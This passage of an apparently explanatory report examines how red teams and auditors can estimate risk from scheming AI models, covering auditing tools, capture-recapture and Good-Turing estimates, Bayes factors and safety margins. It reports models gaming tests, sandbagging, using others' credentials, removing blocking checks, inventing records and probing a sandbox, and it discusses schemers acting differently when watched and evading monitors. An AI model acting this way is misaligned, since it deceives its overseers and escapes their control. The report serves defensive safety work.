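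| Extra tool given to the auditor | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None, only ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| A helper model that has the target continue many pieces of plain text | 58.0% |
| A helper model that has the target write many user messages | 53.2% |
| A helper model that supplies many openings for the target's replies | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations from a general-purpose auditing tool | 30.9% |
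| An internal adjustment meant to make the target more honest | 22.3% |

The helper model made a large difference. Without it, the auditor had access to the first three methods but did no better than with ordinary conversation, partly because it often didn't use them. Some tools did harm. For example, the adjustment for honesty often led models to admit to faults they didn't have, and the auditor wasted effort on these false leads.

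Even good evidence didn't always lead the auditor to the right answer. One planted behavior was to write code that passed a set of known tests without solving the problem. A sparse autoencoder picked up patterns related to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the auditor kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that it is easy to check a hypothesis but hard to come up with the right one. A stronger auditor than Haiku 4.5 might do better.

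Results also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behavior. Averaged over the tools, audits succeeded 51.3% of the time on models that had learned it from documents describing it and had received milder training against confessing. The average was 22.2% on models that had learned it from demonstrations and had received stricter training against confessing. On this harder group, nine of the twelve tools made the auditor worse, and none improved its success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues don't know which group is more like the models that developers will need to audit.

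OpenAI tests its own models with auditor agents, which have a large amount of computing power and can change the task and the environment, watch how the model responds, and adapt the next attempt. The agents have caught models using other people's credentials to finish a task, removing checks that blocked their progress, and inventing replacement records without telling the user. One model tried to get past its sandbox to recover lost data. When a finding exposes a gap in the company's tests, researchers confirm it and build a fixed test for later models. They can also check whether existing safeguards would have caught the behavior.

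These agents search for unknown problems in real models, which is close to what a red team needs. OpenAI hasn't said how much the agents miss. It plans to publish more results and to make such audits a core part of its safety arguments.

*Audit tools of the trade* (2026) reports that the information an automated auditor elicits can depend on the background material it receives. In the paper's audits of harmful compliance, GPT-5.6 refused to act as the auditor so often that only the runs that gave it a real codebase to work with produced usable results.

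### Planted secrets and natural ones

A red team examining a new model doesn't know what kind of secret to look for, and nobody has planted one. Few of the experiments match both conditions.

| Experiment | What the auditors knew | Origin of the secret |
|---|---|---|
| Password-locked models | Which abilities were locked | Planted |
| Secret word, encoded instruction and user's gender | What kind of secret each model had | Planted |
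| Sandbagging game | That some models might underperform, and on which tests | Planted |
| Hidden objective | That they should look for concerning behavior | Planted |
| The 56 models with planted behaviors | That each model had one | Planted |
| Limited training of Qwen3.6-35B | Which behavior to test for | Natural |
| Predicting the effect of prompt edits | The behavior and a possible cause | Natural |
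| OpenAI's auditor agents | No specific behavior to find | Natural |

Researchers plant secrets so that they know the right answer and can measure success, but planting can make a secret easier to find. For an earlier draft of their paper, Cywiński and colleagues trained two of their models without mixing in unrelated conversations, and reading internal activity then worked unrealistically well. They later added at least ten times as much unrelated material as material about the secret. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) also found that how well interpretability tools work on a planted behavior depends strongly on the training method.

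Planted secrets may also be easier to draw out by training than knowledge from a model's main training. In a small-scale test, Greenblatt and colleagues found that models that had learned to hide an ability from the start of their training took two to four times as many examples to unlock as models that had learned to hide it in later fine-tuning, although the number was still small. Knowledge from main training would be more like the ability hidden from the start.

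Some planted secrets may be harder to find than natural ones. Taylor and colleagues directly trained their sandbagging models to underperform, so the models never had to reason about when to do it. A model that came to sandbag on its own might reveal its plan in its written reasoning. But a model with its own goals might also resist elicitation, and experiments with planted secrets can't show how well that would work.

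These results are probably better than a red team should expect, because the auditors in most of these experiments knew or had good reason to suspect that there was something to find, and so kept looking. A red team has to decide when to stop, and it may learn very little from an unsuccessful search. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that its model has a hidden behavior. Its audit never raises a false alarm and would find such a behavior 22% of the time, the average for the harder group of planted models. If the audit finds nothing, the chance of a hidden behavior falls only to about 44%.

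## Allowing for attacks nobody tested

When a red team stops searching, it knows which attacks worked but not which ones it missed. Some statistical methods use the pattern of what a search found to estimate how much it missed. They can work for attacks the testers would have found with more time, but they give no information about attacks the testers would never have thought of.

### Estimating from overlap

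Biologists use capture-recapture to count animals that they can't see all at once. Geer (2015), in *The Undiscovered*, explains the method with frogs in a pond. Someone catches 41 frogs, marks them and puts them back. A week later they catch 62, and 6 of these have marks. If the marked share of the second catch matches the marked share of the whole pond, then

total = (first catch × second catch) / number caught both times

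which gives about 424 frogs. Geer prefers a slightly corrected formula that gives 377.

Suppose two red teams separately attack the same system. One finds 40 weaknesses and the other finds 30, with 20 in common. The second team found half of the first team's weaknesses, so its 30 are presumably about half of all the weaknesses, which would make the total about 60. Together the teams found 50 different ones, so about 10 remain undiscovered.

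Suppose the system also has 25 weaknesses that neither team could have thought of. The teams still find 40 and 30 with 20 in common, so the estimate is still 60. But the true total is now 85, and 35 weaknesses remain unseen instead of 10. The estimate would still be 60 if there were 250 such weaknesses.

The formula assumes that the teams search independently and that every weakness is equally easy to find. If both teams tend to find the same easy weaknesses, they overlap more and the estimate falls. With 25 weaknesses in common instead of 20, the estimate would be 48, and only 3 would seem to remain. Two teams that think alike therefore look more thorough than they are, as do two monitors with correlated errors. The extreme case is a weakness that neither team could conceive of, which they would not find however long they searched.

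A second method, which Geer also describes, removes each weakness once someone finds it and compares two searches of equal effort:

total = (first search)² / (first search − second search)

*The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery*, a blog post by Aggarwal and Singh for the security company HackerOne, applies this formula to made-up numbers. If human testers find 80 flaws and then 60, the estimated total is 320. If an AI system finds 800 and then 720, it is 8,000. If both searched the same software, the human testers' estimate covered only the flaws that people like them could find.

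### The chance that the next failure is new

The Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, approximates the probability that the next case will be of a kind nobody has seen yet. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) explains that the estimate is the share of cases in the sample whose kind appeared exactly once. If a developer runs 1,000 tasks and 30 kinds of failure each appear once, the chance that the next task will produce a new kind is about 3%. When many kinds appear only once, there are probably many others that the sample missed.

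The same paper cites a guarantee on the error. With N independent samples, and with probability at least 1 − γ, the estimate is within

1/N + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ) / N)

of the truth. At 95% confidence, this comes to about 16 percentage points for 1,000 samples and 1.6 points for 100,000. A guarantee this loose is little use for rare failures.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) develops a tighter method for deciding when to stop testing. A developer that keeps checking the estimated chance of a new kind of failure, and stops as soon as it looks low enough, may stop because of a lucky run. The paper's upper bound on that chance stays valid however often the developer checks it. The method works like a gambler who bets on each task that the chance is below some level. The gambler loses money whenever a new kind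 of failure appears and wins a little whenever one doesn't, so a large fortune is evidence that the chance is that low.

They tried the method on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, after sorting the failures in them into 538 kinds. On average, it took 3,045 sessions to show that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10%.

The Good-Turing estimate fails for private knowledge in the same way as capture-recapture, because it describes only the next draw from the same source. Applied to attacks that a red team thought of, it estimates how likely the team's next idea is to be new. An idea the team would never have can't be that next idea, so it adds nothing to the estimate.

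If the sample consists of tasks, the test tasks have to resemble real use or differ from it in a known way. A scheming model can defeat this by behaving differently when it believes the situation is real. Li and colleagues also point out that their bound does not account for how bad a failure would be. No method based on sampling can put an upper limit on expected harm if an event too rare to show up in the sample could do unlimited damage.

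Other methods can measure much rarer failures, but only ones that testers already know to look for. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) estimates failure rates as low as one in a billion. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) predicts how often a chosen behavior will appear over far more queries than the testers ran. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) predicts how the risk grows as an attacker makes more attempts. These methods could give a more accurate success rate for a known attack, but they wouldn't reveal a better attack.

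### How the estimates did in software inspection

Software engineers have been trying capture-recapture since the 1970s. Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001) recount in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* that in 1972 Mills proposed planting fake defects in a program. The share that testers found would indicate how many real defects they had missed. Musa and colleagues later objected that planted defects are much easier to find than real ones. The same may be true of the secrets that researchers plant in AI models.

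Briand and colleagues tested six versions of the method on inspections by software professionals at NASA. The inspectors read requirements documents that each contained 15 to 29 known defects. The researchers grouped the inspectors into every possible team of a given size and compared each team's estimate with the known total.

The estimates were generally too low. With fewer than four inspectors, no version was satisfactory. The best version for three inspectors allows for some defects being harder to find than others, and its median error was an underestimate of 27%. Estimates were better with larger teams, though some versions occasionally gave extreme overestimates.

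Even these results may look somewhat better than they should. In the NASA documents, the known defects were those people had detected later in development, so a defect that nobody ever noticed would be missing from both the answer key and the estimate.

Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam (1995), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also found that the method underestimated the number of remaining defects. A correction based on past experience improved their estimates. But by 2004 the method had seen little practical use. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, published that year, found that most software research on the method had focused on evaluating it, and the paper called for more experience of applying it.

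No published study appears to apply capture-recapture to red teams attacking an AI model. But the work on coding agents uses Good-Turing methods, and so does *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), which estimates how much of a machine-learning system's real use falls into conditions with too little test data. Neither deals with a model that is trying to hide something.

A study of ordinary bugs suggests that capture-recapture results for AI would be hard to interpret. *PROBE* (2026) had ten AI models search whole code repositories and compared their findings with the bugs human maintainers had fixed. The best model found 20.8% of the maintainers' bugs, although most of the bugs the models reported were real. The models tended to find local faults, such as wrong arithmetic, while the maintainers more often fixed incomplete handling of input and errors in parts of the code other programs use.

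A human team and an AI team with such different habits would find few of the same attacks, so the formula would give a high total. Two human teams might share many more of their findings, and the formula would then give a reassuringly low total for the same system.

### How much a clean test of motives can prove

Untested attacks would matter less if the developer could be confident that its model wasn't scheming. Behavioral red-teaming tests for scheming by searching for inputs that make the model do something very bad. Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety group Redwood Research argues in *Behavioral red-teaming is unlikely to produce clear, strong evidence* that such a search could show that a model is scheming, but is unlikely to show convincingly that it isn't.

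He measures the strength of evidence with a Bayes factor, which is how many times more likely the evidence is under one hypothesis than under another. Suppose a developer starts with a 20% chance that its model is a schemer. It wants a test that blocks 95% of schemers and only 10% of harmless models. The chance that it ends up deploying a schemer is then 20% × 5%, or 1%. A harmless model passes this test 90% of the time and a schemer passes 5% of the time, so the Bayes factor for a pass is

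0.90 / 0.05 = 18

or about 20, as Shlegeris puts it.

If a test gives the wrong answer 10% of the time for either kind of model, a harmless model passes 90% of the time and a schemer 10%, so the Bayes factor is only 9. The odds that the model is a schemer were 1 to 4 before the test. A pass changes them to 1 to 36, a probability of about 2.7%, compared with about 1.4% for the stricter test. Shlegeris thinks that behavioral red-teaming might achieve a factor of 2, and that even 10 would be really hard. A factor of 2 would leave the probability at about 11%.

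Repeating the test adds little evidence in Shlegeris's example, because the 10% is doubt about whether the technique works on this model at all, and running it again doesn't remove that doubt. If one in ten possible schemers would pass every time, the combined factor can never exceed 10, because a harmless model can't pass more than 100% of the time. Two tests with a factor of 9 each would give 81 if they were independent, but these aren't. Kaur similarly argues that if a model adopts a single strategy whenever it suspects a test, that limits how much all the tests together can reveal.

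A failed test can also be ambiguous, because the developer might not know whether it has caught a schemer or confused a harmless model. Testers who search hard enough will probably find inputs that make any current model misbehave, and ordinary models make strange mistakes that aren't part of any plan.

The factor of 2 is Shlegeris's judgment, and how much evidence a developer needs depends on its initial estimate of the chance of scheming. If that estimate were 2% instead of 20%, a factor of 2 would already bring it down to about 1%. But developers disagree about the initial estimate, and Shlegeris expects that a company wanting to release its model could interpret messy results in its own favor. He has more confidence in safety arguments that the model can't cause the harm, or that safeguards would stop it if it tried. Those arguments require an estimate of how well the model could attack.

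### A simple risk sum

If testers can't show that their best attack is at least as good as the model's, they can still estimate the average risk. Let b be the success rate they measured and q the chance that the model has decisive private knowledge, meaning knowledge that would let it beat their best attack. Let s be its success rate if it has that knowledge. Then

risk = (1 − q)b + qs

This is the chance that an attack succeeds if the model is scheming and makes one. It also assumes a model without decisive knowledge would do as well as the red team, which is generous to the model. All the numbers in the table are invented.

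| Case | q | b | s | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5% | 2% | 60% | 4.9% |
| Half the measured rate | 5% | 1% | 60% | about 4.0% |
| Half the chance of decisive knowledge | 2.5% | 2% | 60% | about 3.5% |
| Half the success rate with that knowledge | 5% | 2% | 30% | 3.4% |
| No measured risk at all | 5% | 0% | 60% | 3.0% |

At the starting point, the attacks the red team knows about contribute 1.9 percentage points of the risk and the unknown ones contribute 3. Halving b therefore lowers the total only from 4.9% to about 4%. A developer that spends all its effort blocking known attacks will soon gain little, unless its safeguards also block unknown ones. Removing permissions the model doesn't need might do this, because it limits what any attack can achieve.

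Nobody has measured q or s for a real model. The sum is still useful for checking whether a conclusion depends on them. If q were 0.1% instead of 5%, the total would be about 2.1%, and the measured rate would again account for most of the risk.

### What the red team can do that the model can't

A model may well know things that its red team doesn't, but this knowledge may not be decisive, because the red team has advantages of its own. Most importantly, it can try an attack many times. Suppose an attack has ten variants, with success rates of 5%, 10%, 15% and so on up to 50%. The red team can test them all and report the 50%. A model that has to pick one without testing any, and can't tell which are better, will succeed 27.5% of the time on average.

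If the model also has an eleventh variant that nobody else knows and that works 60% of the time, but it still has to pick at random, its average rises only to about 30%, well below the red team's 50%. A real model could probably choose better than at random, but the secret variant is decisive only if the model has some reason to prefer it.

If the red team runs each variant only a few times, the highest score is probably partly due to luck, so the reported rate will also tend to be a little too high, which errs on the side of safety.

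The red team also learns at once whether the monitor caught an attack, and can change the attack before trying again. A deployed model often never learns how the monitor judged its actions, and a failed attempt may lead the developer to shut it down. If many copies of the model are running, others may still be able to try after one fails, but they can't learn from the failure unless some record of the outcome reaches them.

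A developer's own team also has the model's weights and the logs of past deployments, so it can fine-tune a copy of the model to play the attacker. Outside testers may get much less. In the red-teaming program in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), for instance, participants could send requests to the defended model and read its replies through an API.

These advantages may shrink as models improve. *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (2025) warns that traditional prompting attacks may stop working once the target is more capable than the testers. Practice helps a team choose and refine its ideas, but the team may still not have thought of the best one.

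### Telling testers more than the model knows

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learns everything about how it works except the key, and this is now a standard assumption in cryptography. A developer can apply Kerckhoffs's principle by telling its red team everything it knows about the safeguards, including the monitor's instructions and measured blind spots, whether or not the model could have discovered this information.

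The developer should hold back only what it can keep secret. For example, it can hold back which actions people will review if it chooses them at random after the model has acted. The model can't have learned that choice from its training data or worked it out from its surroundings.

Telling the testers more makes more of the risk measurable, though it doesn't make the model safer. Suppose the extra information raises b from 2% to 4%, because the testers find better attacks, and lowers q from 5% to 2%, because the model knows less that the testers don't. The total risk barely changes, from 4.9% to 5.1%. But the measured part rises from 1.9 to 3.9 points, and the developer can work on blocking those attacks.

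As with any conservative bound, the drawback is that the estimate may be too high.

The principle doesn't cover knowledge that the developer lacks, because a full description of a system doesn't include every technique for attacking it. Outside cryptographers had the complete DES algorithm, for example, but most of them didn't know about differential cryptanalysis.

### Using different kinds of tester

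Testers with different backgrounds are more likely to notice different things. To make a first estimate of how many flaws a system has, Geer suggests at least three independent penetration tests, in which hired testers try to break into it. The NASA inspections suggest that four would be a safer minimum.

AI testers from different developers can also complement each other. In *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), models from OpenAI, Google and xAI looked for defects that researchers had planted in written instructions for AI agents. Each developer's model missed different defects, so together the models found all of them. Claude had written and audited the original instructions, and the paper acknowledges that a clean audit by one model family shows only that the work is consistent by that family's standards.

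This was one case study with planted defects, and larger comparisons have found that models from different developers share many mistakes. The results from PROBE suggest that people and models may differ more from each other than two models do, so a team of both is probably better. But adding testers can't cover a technique that none of them would think of. When a new tester finds nothing new, the developer can't tell whether the list is complete or the new tester thinks like the others.

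### Adding a margin

Engineers often allow for what they don't know by adding a safety margin. The obvious way is to multiply the measured success rate by some factor, such as two. The risk sum shows why this works badly for private knowledge. Rearranging it gives

risk = b + q(s − b)

so the right margin is an amount to add. With the starting numbers, it is 5% × 58%, or 2.9 points, and the total is about two and a half times the measured rate. If the measured rate were only 0.1%, the margin would be about 3 points and the total about 31 times the measured rate. Doubling a very low rate therefore gives the least protection when the red team's results look best.

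The developer also needs a margin for chance. Kaur calculates that if 520 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.57% at 95% confidence. Dividing three by the number of attempts gives roughly the same answer. But if an expert makes a hundred attempts, each building on the last, those attempts aren't independent and together count as one trial of a campaign. If five separate campaigns all fail, the true success rate for campaigns of that kind could still be as high as about 45%.

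Choosing q and s is harder, because it requires some record of how often red teams fall short. Kaur recommends a positive control, which means running the same procedure on a model known to have the capability. For private knowledge, researchers could teach several models useful facts that the red team lacks, then count how often the red team's estimate was too low. This would repeat Mills's 1972 idea and share its weakness, since planted knowledge may be easier to find. If a real schemer recognized the test and the control models didn't, the control would make the procedure look better than it is.

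Research on software inspection gives mixed evidence on corrections of this kind. Wohlin and colleagues got better estimates by using experience from earlier inspections, but Briand and colleagues found limits to the approach in theory and in their data. Both groups could learn from documents with known defects. Developers have no confirmed schemers to check a margin for untested attacks against, so they have to choose its size by judgment.

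### Testing after release

Red-teaming can continue once a model is in use. This helps testers account for details of the deployment, because they no longer have to build a convincing copy of it. Partly for this reason, Shlegeris recommends red-teaming throughout deployment for monitors that the developer doesn't trust. The developer can also repeat its tests when someone publishes a new attack technique or when the model gets new tools.

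A clean record after release is still weak evidence about a schemer. The blog post *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* argues that people who attack AI models may do better to save a good attack until models are more capable. By its calculation, an attacker might wait months or years at roughly the current pace of progress. Defenders then see only the attacks that people are willing to use now, and the safeguards look stronger than they are. The calculation depends on assumptions about how long an attack stays useful, but a scheming model could have the same reason to wait.

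Watching a deployed model also can't reveal an attack that the monitor misses and nobody notices afterwards. If someone does notice, the developer can add the technique to its tests and protect against it next time. This helps much less if the first attack does irreversible damage, so tests after release protect better against attacks a model would have to repeat than against one that has to work only once.
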